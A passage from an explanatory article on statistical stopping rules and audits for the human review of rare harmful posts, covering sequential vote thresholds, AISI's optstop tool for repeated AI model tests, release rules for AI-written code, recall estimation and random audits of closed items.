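Here π₁ and π₀ are the base rates of the rare and common classes, *w*₁ and *w*₀ are the losses from a miss and a false alarm, and *c* is the cost of a review. Without a review cap, the best limits on the posterior are constant from one review to the next. *Exact boundaries in sequential testing for phase-type distributions* explains that they are also the same for every prior, so the organisation doesn't have to recalculate them when the base rate changes.

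If a false alarm again costs as much as 50 reviews, the best rule in the invented case depends on the cost of a miss:

| Cost of a miss, in reviews | Lead needed to close as acceptable |
|---|---|
| Up to about 90 | 1 vote |
| About 90 to 330 | 2 votes |
| About 330 to 1,300 | 3 votes |

The lead needed to close a post as harmful is four votes in each case.

This method doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find any particular share of the rare class. If the base rate is 1% and a miss is given the same weight as 200 reviews, the best policy under this method is to review nothing and miss every harmful post. Review becomes worthwhile only when a miss is given the weight of about 230 reviews. An organisation that considers such a result unacceptable has either given misses too little weight or wants a guarantee about the miss rate for its own sake. In the second case, limits on the likelihood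 ratio suit it better.

Li, Chen and colleagues prove that, under a review cap, the two best limits either stay where they are or move closer together as the cap approaches. Suppose a miss is as bad as 200 extra reviews and a false alarm is as bad as 50, so that removing a post is the better choice once its probability of being harmful exceeds 20%. A post at 2.7% is worth another review early on. If only one review remains, a "harmful" vote would raise the probability to just 10%, which would not change the decision, so review of the post should end. The 20% threshold also applies to posts that reach the cap, so a post at 31% should be removed even though it is more likely to be acceptable.

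The rule still needs a base rate to set its starting point. Li, Chen and colleagues show that an organisation can estimate this rate from the data, and that the average loss approaches the minimum if the estimate approaches the true rate. The final labels from the 95% rule would be unsuitable for this estimate because they understate the true rate.

Costs and confidence also have to be measured properly. Lonkar notes that a stricter threshold is guaranteed to reduce the average loss on accepted items only if confidence is related to loss in the right way. If an AI is most confident about the kind of post on which its errors do the most harm, a higher threshold increases the share of those posts among the ones it accepts. The cost of a review can also change. As the queue grows in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the outputs that look safest lose their review first, including rare items that resemble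 common ones.

### The remedies side by side

The table compares the rules for 1,000 posts, 10% of them harmful, and reviewers who are right 80% of the time. The first column gives the condition for closing a post as acceptable, then the lead needed to close it as harmful.

| Rule | Remedy that leads to it | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Posts labelled harmful that are acceptable | Reviews per post |
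|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 1; lead of 4 | None (95% for both answers) | 24.9% | 0.3% | 3 of 78 (3.4%) | 1.9 |
| Lead of 1 and at least two "acceptable" votes; lead of 4 | Minimum number of votes | 12.9% | 0.3% | 3 of 90 (3.4%) | 3.0 |
| Lead of 2; lead of 4 | Minimum lead, or a miss that costs 90 to 330 reviews | 6.2% | 0.4% | 3 of 97 (3.4%) | 3.6 |
| Lead of 3; lead of 4 | *L* = 0.6%, or likelihood-ratio limits for 5% misses and 0.5% false alarms | 1.6% | 0.4% | 3 of 102 (3.4%) | 5.1 |
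| Lead of 3; lead of 3 | Likelihood-ratio limits for 5% of each error, or an even start | 1.5% | 1.5% | 14 of 112 (12.3%) | 4.8 |

For ordinary posts and reviewers, then, the bias is easy to correct, but the number of reviews needed to find each additional harmful post rises steeply. Raising the lead from one to two takes about 87 reviews per additional harmful post found, and raising it from two to three takes about 330. Raising it to four would take about 1,300, because nearly all the posts this reopens are acceptable.

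The last two rules miss almost the same number of harmful posts. Requiring a fourth vote before a post closes as harmful prevents ten wrong removals per 1,000 posts, and each one prevented takes about 25 extra reviews. That is probably worthwhile for a platform that removes posts automatically. If a "harmful" label only sends the post to a specialist, an even start is the better choice, unless the specialist's time on that post is worth more than 25 ordinary reviews.

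### Stopping repeated tests of AI models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses a similar asymmetry for a different task. Its testers ask a model the same question several times because the answers vary. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes *optstop*, a tool that ends the repetitions early. It calculates a range that contains the model's success rate with 97% probability, for each question and for a whole group of questions. Testing stops when the range is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points, or has stopped shrinking.

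When a model fails every early attempt, the estimated range for its success rate soon becomes narrow and close to zero. Yet on a dangerous task, a single success could be the most important result of the test. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the target, so the actual range must be narrower than 1 percentage point before testing can stop.

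Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings with about 2,000 planned attempts each (200 questions, ten attempts per question). It would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. These results don't show that the tool is safe for rare events, because the lowest success rate was about 5% and the extra caution never applied. In the setting with the largest saving, testing would have stopped after 54 questions, with one attempt at each, and would have missed any unusual failure on the other 146.

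A separate simulation tested the extra caution on a model that succeeded in 0.65% of attempts. Without it, testing stopped after 120 attempts with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times too high. With the factor of five, it stopped after 910 attempts with an estimate of 0.8%. If attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is 46% in 120 attempts and 0.3% in 910. Factors of 10 and 50 used most of the 2,000 attempts and improved the estimate only slightly.

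In that simulation, however, the extra caution applied whenever the estimate was below 10%, while the tool's default threshold is 1%. If the tool uses that same early estimate of 2.7%, the default would not trigger the extra caution, and the tool would still have stopped after 120 attempts. Because early estimates are so rough, the safeguard's threshold needs to be well above the rate of the rare events it is meant to protect.

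Optstop measures a success rate, so its stopping rule can't be copied directly to the review of single items, but a review rule can also be more cautious on one side. In the invented case, dividing the permitted error for "acceptable" by five, from 5% to 1%, would require a two-vote lead and reduce the miss rate to 6.2%. The organisation can calculate the limit from the miss rate it wants, which is an advantage over optstop, where the factor of five is a judgment based on simulations.

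AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends trying the tool first on completed tests, then in "shadow mode", where testing runs in full and the software only records when it would have stopped. A platform could do the same with reviews for a few weeks and count the posts with a final "harmful" label that an early stop would have missed. The trial would still require the full number of reviews, and like any replay, it would not reveal cases where the full vote is also wrong.

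### Releasing work when scores are not probabilities

All the rules so far multiply odds, so using them requires knowing how much a vote or a score should change the odds. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, study a case where nobody knows this. An AI writes a program, an automatic check scores it, and the AI revises it, round after round. The scores are not probabilities, and a bad program gets a new chance of a high score in every round. A rule that releases a program after one high score will therefore eventually release an incorrect one.

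Their method compares each score with a reference pool of wrong answers that had scored well. If the pool contains *n* scores and *k* of them are at least as high as the new one, the new score gets the value

(1 + *k*)/(*n* + 1)

A small value means that even good-looking failures rarely score so high. The method turns each value into a factor that averages at most 1 on tasks the AI can't solve, multiplies the factors from all rounds, and releases the answer when the product reaches 1/α. A gambler who starts with one coin in a game that isn't in his favour has at most a 10% chance of ever holding ten. For the same reason, the chance of a release on a task the AI can't solve is at most α, however often the system looks at the evidence.

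Cho and Sun tested this on Python problems with a small coding model, which had ten attempts at each. A program's score was the share of 30 visible tests it passed, and 70 hidden tests determined whether it was right. The pool held 170 wrong programs, of which 24 had passed all 30 visible tests. Even a perfect score therefore got a value of 25/171, or 0.15, and multiplied the evidence by only about 1.6. Starting with no accumulated evidence, it takes six perfect scores to reach the limit of 10.

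| Rule | Released on 30 tasks the model never solved | Released on 148 tasks it solved at least once | Released programs that were wrong, on those 148 tasks | Average round of release, on those 148 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference pool, α = 10% | 0% | 77% | 0% | 6.3 |
| Release when the model is confident | 77% | 78% | 12% | 2.0 |
| Release when the score is high and stable | 23% | 93% | 3% | 2.5 |

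The safer rule took two to three times as many rounds. With only 30 unsolved tasks, the true rate of false releases could be almost 10% even though none were observed.

One of those tasks shows how the guarantee can fail. The model had to write a program that checks whether two lists follow the same pattern. It never wrote a correct one, but every attempt passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. Each round multiplied the evidence by 1.185, which brought it to 5.5 after ten rounds. At that rate it would have passed 10 in round 14. The guarantee rests on the assumption that, whatever has happened before, the next score on an unsolvable task is no more likely to be high than a score drawn from the pool. Here the same misleading score was almost certain to recur, and the limit of ten rounds prevented the error. Cho and Sun calculate that small departures from the assumption add up, so that a mismatch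 of 5 percentage points per round can raise a 10% limit to at least 16% over ten rounds.

To use the method for human review, an organisation would have to reverse the roles, because it wants to limit misses. "Release" would mean closing a post as acceptable, and the pool would consist of harmful posts that had looked acceptable. Suppose reviewers cast yes-or-no votes, and vote "acceptable" on 51% of the posts in the pool and on 95% of acceptable posts. Each "acceptable" vote then multiplies the evidence by 0.95/0.51, or about 1.9. To keep misses to 5%, the evidence must reach 20, which takes five "acceptable" votes in a row. If reviewers were right 80% of the time on both kinds of post, three would be enough.

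The guarantee would cover harmful posts that are no harder to recognise than those in the pool. Measuring reviewers on hard cases therefore protects unusual items better than measuring them on average ones, but the pool would not include a new kind of coded threat. The organisation would also need experts to identify the harmful posts that others had missed.

### What no threshold repairs

Stricter rules require more votes of the same kind. The next table shows the effect when harmful posts are harder to recognise than the rule assumes. In every case, a post is closed as harmful once the votes for "harmful" lead by four.

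| How reviewers see the harmful posts | Missed, lead of 1 closes as acceptable | Missed, lead of 2 | Missed, lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of reviewers recognise each post | 25% | 6% | 1.6% |
| Nobody recognises one post in ten, and 89% of reviewers recognise each of the others | 21% | 11% | 10% |
| 55% recognise each post | 71% | 53% | 40% |
| 40% recognise each post | 92% | 88% | 85% |

Requiring a larger lead barely helps when most reviewers are wrong. If the organisation required the same lead for both answers, more votes would make the results worse, as they did for majority votes on blood-cell images. The miss rate for posts that 40% of reviewers recognise would rise from 60% with one vote to 88% with a required lead of five.

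The second row shows the effect of shared errors. Reviewers recognise 80% of harmful posts on average, as in the first row, so a test of average accuracy would not distinguish the two rows. But in the second row, all the reviewers miss the same one in ten harmful posts, so more votes cannot bring the miss rate below 10%.

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) state in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* that a majority vote of independent reviewers finds the right answer in every class as the group grows, provided that reviewers are right more than half the time on average in each class separately. If specialists recognise 90% of harmful posts and everyone else recognises 30%, more than a third of the reviewers have to be specialists, however accurate the group is on acceptable posts.

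Singer and colleagues also propose a statistical model that estimates each reviewer's ability separately for each class, along with the difficulty of each item. They compared it with four other methods on 33 sets of recorded labels, and it consistently found the largest share of items in the rarest class. Such a model can give more weight to the few people who recognise rare items. But it infers the true answers from the votes, which contain little evidence of the right answer if nearly everyone misses the same kind of item.

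Cho and Sun prove a more general limit for their release problem that also applies to votes. Any rule can flag a larger share of harmful posts than of acceptable posts only to the extent that the records of the two groups differ. The coded threats in the earlier example drew the same votes as acceptable posts, so a rule that removed half of the threats would also remove half of the acceptable posts.

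The remedy in these cases is a different reviewer or different evidence. Li and colleagues send a post that looks acceptable to the source whose "acceptable" answer is most informative. One such source is the strict reviewer described earlier, who flags 95% of harmful posts and passes 60% of acceptable ones. If a strict reviewer judges every post first and ordinary reviewers continue with those still undecided, the plain 95% rule misses 10.9% of harmful posts instead of 24.9%, with an average of 2.8 reviews per post. Finding each additional harmful post this way takes about 59 reviews, compared with 87 when a second "acceptable" vote from an ordinary reviewer is required.

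The same reviewers sometimes do better with different information. Reviewers who see the AI's "acceptable" label and follow it half the time recognise 40% of harmful posts, as in the last row of the table. If hiding the label restored their accuracy to 80%, the miss rate at a lead of three would fall from 85% to 1.6%. Balanced feedback and recalibration, both tested in the DiagnosUs experiment, can also bring reviewers' accuracy back above one half. To recognise a coded threat, a reviewer may need the earlier messages in the conversation or help from someone who knows the group that uses the code.

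The organisation must know which posts need this treatment. It can route posts by features it can see in advance, such as language, topic or an unfamiliar format, and it can send posts that reviewers disagree on to a specialist. Both methods can miss posts that nearly everyone misreads in the same way. To find those, the organisation has to audit items already closed under the rule.

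## Estimating what was missed after review has stopped

Review records show which harmful posts people found, but not which ones they passed. The miss rate depends on how many of each there are, so an organisation can't calculate it from its own votes. Estimates made during review have a further problem, because the estimate often determines when review ends. Researchers have studied this problem closely in the screening of ranked document collections.

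### Recall and sequential bias

For harmful posts, recall (the share of relevant items found) is one minus the miss rate. Lewis and colleagues distinguish recall from *elusion*, the share of unread documents that are relevant. Low elusion does not guarantee high recall. If 2% of 9,000 unread documents are relevant, reviewers have missed 180. Recall is then about 97% if they have found 5,000 relevant documents, but only about 36% if they have found 100.

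If a team estimates recall from a random sample labelled in advance and stops reviewing the first time the estimate meets its target, its actual recall will on average be below the target, as in the earlier example. This error is called *sequential bias*.

The size of the bias can be calculated from the order in which reviewers find the relevant documents. In a large collection, the *r* relevant documents that are in the random sample divide this sequence into *r* + 1 gaps of equal average length. When reviewers reach the *j*th of these *r* documents, the estimated recall is *j*/*r*, but they have found an average of only *j*/(*r* + 1) of all the relevant documents. If they stop at the eighth of ten, the estimated recall is 80% but the average recall is 73%.

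Lewis and colleagues fix the number of marks in advance so that recall reaches the target with 95% confidence. If the target is 80%, each mark has an 80% chance of lying in the first 80% of the line. A team that waits until it has found all 14 marks in a sample of 14 stops too early only if all of them lie in that first 80%, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 13 marks the probability is 5.5%, which is above the 5% limit, so 14 is the smallest sample that works. The table gives the number of marks the team must find for several sample sizes, with the average recall from the formula above.

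| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must reach | Average recall at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% |
| 22 | 21 | 91% |
| 50 | 45 | 88% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

A larger sample lets the team stop closer to its target, which can save more reading than the sample adds. For one category of documents, the longest of 100 simulated reviews took 14 times as much reading with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30. The smallest sample led to the least total reading for a category that made up only 0.24% of the collection. Finding each relevant document for that sample meant labelling about 410 irrelevant ones, and the ranking was good enough that the main review finished quickly even with a small sample.

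*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticises rules of this kind for ignoring the cost of reaching the recall target. It proposes stopping when further reading would not improve the decision that the screening informs by enough to justify the cost.

### Testing the unread documents

A team can also pause the ranked review and sample the unread documents. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) uses such a sample to test whether recall is still below the target.

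Suppose reviewers have found 190 relevant documents, 2,000 documents remain unread and the target is 95% recall. If ten relevant documents remain, recall is 190/200 = 95%, so it is below the target only if at least 11 remain. The team draws unread documents at random. If 11 of the 2,000 are relevant, there is only a 5% chance that about 475 draws will include none of them. A team that makes 475 draws and finds nothing relevant can therefore stop with 95% confidence that it has reached the target. If it finds one relevant document, it needs about 675 draws in total. These probabilities come from the *hypergeometric distribution*, which describes draws without replacement.

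The test requires a lot of reading when relevant documents are rare. In one computer science collection, the ranked review had found 45 of 47 relevant documents, with 5,029 still unread. To establish 95% recall, the team would have had to rule out three or more relevant documents among those 5,029. That would take nearly 3,200 draws, even if every document drawn was irrelevant.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated reviews of 21 collections, 100 times each, with a target of 95% recall.

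| Rule for stopping | Reviews that missed the target | Documents left unread |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of unread documents | 3.3% | 15% on average |
| Same test on documents already read in ranked order | 0.95% | 17% on average |
| Number of relevant documents estimated from an initial sample | 39.7% | most often none |
| 50 irrelevant documents in a row | 39% | 41% on average |

The test in the second row treats the latest documents read from the ranking as if they were a random sample. This is cautious if the software ranks relevant documents ahead of irrelevant ones, since the unread documents should then contain an even smaller share of relevant ones. But if the software ranks an unusual kind of relevant document last, this assumption fails, and the run of irrelevant documents before it would look like evidence that nothing was left.

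The method also checks the result after every document without adjusting for the repeated tests. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge this and argue that the low failure rates make it a minor concern in practice.

### When a sample contains no rare items

Finding no rare items in a random sample does not rule them out. If a share *p* of items is rare, the chance that 300 random draws include none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the base rate is about 1%. The *rule of three* generalizes this, giving an upper limit of about 3/*n* after *n* draws with no rare item.

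Suppose a platform has closed 9,000 posts as acceptable, and a random check of 300 of them finds nothing harmful. Up to about 90 harmful posts could remain among the 9,000. Missing 90 would mean missing about 8% of all harmful posts if reviewers had found 1,000 elsewhere, but three quarters if they had found only 30.

The limit falls slowly as the sample grows. Ruling out ten or more missed posts among the 9,000 takes about 2,300 checks that find nothing, and ruling out even one takes 8,550. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no audit can do fundamentally better without further assumptions. To rule out *m* missed items among *N* excluded ones, any valid audit that usually succeeds when nothing is missing must check a number of excluded items roughly proportional to *N*/*m*. This holds even if the auditor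 uses earlier results to choose what to check next and labels every item that was not excluded.

### Stopping at a fixed number of rare items

An auditor who expects very few rare items may prefer to keep drawing items until a set number of rare ones has turned up. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane described this method, called *inverse sampling*, in 1945. It guarantees a minimum number of rare items, but the auditor must then estimate the base rate differently.

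Suppose the auditor stops at the fifth rare item, which happens to be the 400th item drawn. The obvious estimate is 5/400, or 1.25%. This is too high on average, because the last item is always rare: its rarity is what ended the search. Haldane's estimate leaves that item out of both counts. If the search stops at the *m*th rare item after *n* items, the estimate is

(*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1)

which gives 4/399, or 1.00%.

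Counting the possible sequences shows why this is right on average. In a search that ends at item *n*, the other *m* − 1 rare items are somewhere in the first *n* − 1 places. Multiplying the number of such arrangements by (*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1) gives the number of ways to place *m* − 2 rare items in *n* − 2 places, which is the number of arrangements for a search that stops one rare item and one draw earlier. The probabilities of all these shorter searches add up to 1. Each original search has one more rare item, so its probability has an extra factor of *p*, and the average is therefore *p*, the base rate.

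When review stops at the *m*th rare item, after *n* outputs, *m*/*n* is too high an estimate of the share of outputs that are rare items. If that share is small, the estimate is too high on average by a factor of about *m*/(*m* − 1), which is 25% too high for a search that stops at the fifth rare item and 100% for one that stops at the second.

If the auditor had planned 400 draws from the start and found five rare items, the unbiased estimate would have been 1.25%. The estimate differs because the stopping plan differs, even though the data are the same. A Bayesian posterior for the base rate would depend on the prior but not on the stopping plan, for the reasons given earlier, so it would be identical in both cases.

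### Random audits of closed items

All of these methods require checking items that the review left out. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no number of labels from inside the reviewed set can put a useful limit on what lies outside it.

An example in *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) shows how little we can learn about recall from the reviewed items alone. Three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. Nobody has judged the other 800, so recall could be anywhere from 13%, if all of them are acceptable, to 100%, if none are.

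Comparing which papers each reviewer found narrows the range. Among the acceptable papers that reviewer 3 did not nominate, reviewers 1 and 2 each found 30 that the other missed, and both found another 6. Reviewer 1 therefore found 6 of reviewer 2's 36 papers, or one in six. If the two work independently, reviewer 1 also found a sixth of all the acceptable papers that reviewer 3 did not nominate. Reviewer 1 found 36, so there are 216 in total, and both reviewers missed 150 of them. If some papers are hard for every reviewer to recognise, the number missed is higher. Recall is then at most 44%, but it could be as low as 13%. An audit of 192 randomly chosen papers from the 800 would estimate the number missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. The size of this audit does not depend on the number of AI reviewers.

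The same method works for a stopping rule. Suppose a platform reviews 10,000 posts and closes 9,000 of them early as acceptable. Specialists check the other 1,000 and confirm that 760 are harmful. The platform then draws 450 of the 9,000 closed posts at random, and the specialists find that 12 of them are harmful. Each audited post stands for 9,000/450 = 20 closed posts, so the estimate is 12 × 20 = 240 missed posts. The margin of error is

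1.96 × 9,000 × √(0.0267 × 0.9733/450 × 0.95) = 131

where the factor of 0.95 allows for the 5% of closed posts that the specialists have checked. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 110 to 370 missed posts.

Harmful posts make up 2.7% of closed posts, as expected from the stopping rule's stated confidence of 97.3%. But the platform has missed 240 of about 1,000 harmful posts, a miss rate of 24%, with a range of about 13% to 33%.

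This interval uses the normal approximation, which is symmetric and works poorly for small counts. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend exact calculations. For this audit, an exact calculation gives about 125 to 410 posts, so the approximation puts the upper limit about 40 posts too low.

The estimate also depends on the auditors' accuracy. If they recognise only 80% of the harmful posts they see, the 12 they found imply 15 in the sample and 300 overall. But if they wrongly flag even 1% of acceptable posts, about four of the 12 would be acceptable posts, making the estimate too high.

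### Weighting by one over the chance of selection

An audit can sample some closed posts at a higher rate than others. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 closed posts are in a dialect that few reviewers speak. The platform audits one in four of these and one in 40 of the others, again 450 audits in total. The specialists find 40 harmful posts in the dialect and two among the rest.

The correct method weights each find by one over its chance of selection. The 40 finds in the dialect count as 4 each and the other two as 40 each, so the estimate is 160 + 80 = 240 missed posts. Scaling up all 42 finds by the same factor would wrongly give 840. The interval is about 125 to 355, somewhat narrower than before, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two finds outside the dialect.

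Every closed post must have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot make up for a post that the audit could never have drawn. For this reason, Gao, Hu and colleagues set a minimum chance in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026). Their method estimates an average human label, such as the share of texts that contain misinformation. It audits items more often when the human label is harder to predict, and uses language models' judgments of all the items to make the estimate more precise. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers, it needed about 870 human labels to narrow the estimate's range to ten percentage points, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

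A range of ten percentage points is much too wide for a share near 3%, so the result provides little evidence about rare classes. They are also harder for such a method to estimate, because it seldom audits items whose label seems certain. If the minimum chance of an audit is 1%, a single harmful post found among those items counts as 100 posts in the estimate.

### Why low-confidence items are not enough

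Organisations often audit only the items on which the AI or the reviewers were least confident. This works well for finding errors but gives a poor estimate of how many there are.

*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) shows how much the error rate among low-confidence labels can differ from the rate in a random sample. An AI agent labelled records of software changes, and two of the authors checked some of them. They removed 31 of the 38 labels that the agent had marked as low-confidence (82%), but only about 4% of labels in a random sample of 293 records. The authors used only the random sample to judge the records that nobody had checked.

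An audit of only low-confidence outputs can also make a system look better than it is, because it misses confident mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of 400,000 labelled documents in which many errors follow a pattern, because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. A model trained on these labels learns to repeat the mistakes confidently. Software that looks for labels the model doubts will therefore miss these errors, and the paper concludes that measuring the error rate requires human review.

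In the invented case, a low-confidence audit would have no lower-confidence posts to select, because every post that the 95% rule closes as acceptable, harmful or not, has the same stated confidence of 97.3%.

Auditing only the posts labelled harmful would not help either, since it reveals false alarms but no misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged records, with extra checks on unflagged records where misses are likely. A plain random sample may contain too few misses for a precise estimate. In the paper's example, 13% of postings belong to the category of interest and the AI labels miss 55% of those, so a random sample of 250 includes only about 18 misses, and it would include fewer if the category were rarer.

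### When unaudited labels become the next prior

An uncorrected miss rate can get worse from one batch to the next. In the earlier example with exact 95% limits, the rule labels 5.6% of the first batch "harmful". If the platform uses that figure as the prior for the second batch, it finds only about a tenth of the harmful posts there and labels only 1.1% of the batch harmful. If it uses 1.1% as the next prior, the third batch starts at almost 99% confidence in "acceptable", which is already above the 95% limit, so the rule closes the whole batch without review.

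This spiral doesn't always happen, because votes come in whole numbers and a slightly lower prior can require the same leads. If 10% of posts are harmful, 7.8% of the first batch are labeled harmful. A prior of 7.8% requires the same leads as a prior of 10%, so the error stops growing. But if 6% of posts are harmful, only 4.6% of the first batch are labeled harmful. That is below the 5% limit, so the whole second batch is closed without review, and there are no further votes that could reveal the mistake.

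The random audit breaks the cycle by letting the next prior include harmful posts that review missed. The platform in the worked example found 760 harmful posts and missed an estimated 240, so its next prior should be 1,000/10,000 = 10%, with a range of about 9% to 11%. The confirmed labels alone would have given 7.6%.

The same thing can happen through the AI's score if developers retrain a model on unaudited labels, as with the classifiers that Epping and colleagues trained on crowd labels. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), a model labelled new sky images, and the researchers kept only labels with at least 95% confidence for further training. The kept labels were highly accurate, but they included too many clear skies and too few mixed ones. A high threshold for accepting labels can therefore leave too few examples of a difficult class, even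 when few of the accepted labels are wrong.

*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) warns that wrong labels accepted in this way can reinforce themselves in later rounds of training, especially when one threshold applies to a whole class. Its method instead raises the threshold in parts of the data where the AI's labels are less reliable.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest measures rule-breaking content separately rather than relying on its moderation results. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year. It estimates *prevalence*, the share of all views that went to content that broke a given policy.

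Each day, the system draws a random sample of posts. A post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant ensures that posts with very low scores can still be selected, and posts without a score are given a typical one. The estimate then weights each post by one over its chance of selection, so a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

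A language model labels the sample. Dobi and colleagues report that this is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much. Before launching a measurement, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority votes of three people, and it continues to check them afterwards.

False alarms cause the greater difficulty when violations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the model recognises 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It then reports a prevalence of 0.19%, almost twice the true figure, and more than half of what it flags is acceptable. If *f* is the false-alarm rate and *r* the share of violations recognised, the correction is

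true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

which gives (0.19% − 0.1%)/(90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction when false alarms become significant, for example when *f* exceeds a tenth of the measured prevalence.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *f* and *r*. If the model and the people who check it all fail to recognise a coded threat, *r* will be too high and the corrected prevalence too low. Prevalence also measures exposure, so a threat that ten people saw hardly affects it. Pinterest keeps the absolute figures for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can't judge how rare the violations are or how precise the estimates are.

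### Steering human labels to one group

Sampling more heavily from a difficult group can make the overall estimate worse. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) estimates how people of different ages rate the politeness of emails and the offensiveness of online comments. GPT-5.2 rates every text, and people rate a small sample to correct for its errors. The method predicts which groups have the largest model errors, collects more human ratings from those groups, and weights each rating by one over its chance of selection.

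The model was least accurate for people aged 50 and over. The table compares the method with a version that chose the human ratings uniformly at random. Errors are in percentage points.

| | Politeness, uniform | Politeness, steered | Offensiveness, uniform | Offensiveness, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from people aged 50 and over | 9.2 | 12.2 | 21.6 | 25.8 |
| Error for people aged 50 and over | 13.6 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
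| Average error across age groups | 6.4 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 6.0 |

Steering helped the targeted group, though only slightly for offensiveness, and increased the average error in both tasks. These are averages of 20 trials with few ratings in each, so the small differences may be due to chance. A platform that steers its audits towards one dialect should similarly expect to learn more about misses in that dialect, but it may learn less about the total number of misses.

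### Testing a rate with AI and human labels

Sometimes an organisation only needs to know whether the rate of missed items is acceptable. SCALE, a test by Ham and colleagues, applies Wald's sequential method to this question.

In the simulations, the rate of positive items is either 10% or 20%. Human labels are always right, and AI reports are right 80% of the time. If a person labels an item positive, the odds in favour of the 20% rate double. A positive AI report multiplies them by only 0.32/0.26 = 1.23, because many of these reports are false alarms. If a person then confirms the report, the odds are multiplied by a further 1.625, for a combined factor of 2.

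SCALE sends each new item either directly to a person or to the AI first, and then sends some of the AI's reports to a person. The choice depends on which rate currently looks more likely and on what the AI reported.

With both error rates limited to 1%, SCALE cost 36% less than the cheaper of using only people or only the AI when a human label cost ten times as much as an AI report. It saved nothing compared with using only people when a human label cost twice as much as an AI report, or compared with using only the AI when a human label cost 50 times as much.

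The basic version requires the AI's accuracy to be known. When it isn't, Ham and colleagues first collect human labels until they have a set number of each kind, a procedure related to inverse sampling. They then compare these labels with the AI's reports and widen the stopping limits to allow for uncertainty about its accuracy. If 10% of items are positive, finding 30 positive ones takes about 300 labels.

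Such tests need many more human labels when rates are low. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes more than 100 times as many labels as distinguishing 10% from 20%, because almost every label is negative and hardly changes the odds.

### Audits that can stop at any time

The interval of 110 to 370 missed posts is valid only if the platform decided on 450 audits in advance. If it instead audits a few posts at a time and stops when the result looks good, its estimate has the same sequential bias as that of a team that stops reviewing as soon as estimated recall reaches its target.

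Lewis and colleagues describe a common version in document review. When a team thinks it has finished, it samples the unread documents. The team stops if the sample contains nothing relevant, and otherwise reads on and tests again later. Suppose 1% of the unread documents are relevant and each sample contains 100 documents. The team has a 37% chance of passing the first test. If further reading doesn't lower that 1%, it has a 75% chance of passing at least one of the first three tests.

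*Confidence sequences* solve this problem. They are series of intervals made wide enough to allow for repeated checks, so that with 95% probability all of them, from the first audit to the last, contain the true value. Gao and colleagues' method produces confidence sequences. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses them to check labels in a fixed dataset, choosing which labels to verify by how much a correction could change the final score. Its method typically needed far fewer audits than others with the same guarantee.

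*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the auditor choose each next case freely, based on hunches and earlier results. The auditor tests the claim that a system performs well enough in every sufficiently large group. Suppose a platform claims that at least 95% of its closed posts in every such group have the right label. The auditor suspects one dialect, bets that only 85% of labels there are right, and draws posts from it at random. The evidence starts at 1. Each wrong label multiplies it by 0.15/0.05 = 3, and each right one multiplies it by 0.85/0.95 = 0.89. The auditor rejects the claim if the evidence reaches 20. Four wrong labels among the first 20 posts would bring it to about 14, and five would bring it to about 46.

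If the platform's claim is true, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, whichever group the auditor turns to next and whenever the auditor stops. This follows from the same gambling argument that Cho and Sun use for releasing AI-written programs. In experiments, Zhou and colleagues' tests were sometimes conclusive after as few as 20 observations.

The auditor uses this freedom to look for trouble, so such an audit can't estimate average performance. The five wrong labels in the dialect would be a good reason to reopen its closed posts, but the platform could not add them to the 12 harmful posts from its random audit and multiply by 20. If the auditor finds nothing, that shows only that this particular search failed. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing the audit establishes good performance in every group only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing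 group that exists. A strategy can fall short of this when, for example, the auditor doesn't know that a code exists and so has no reason to look for the people who use it.
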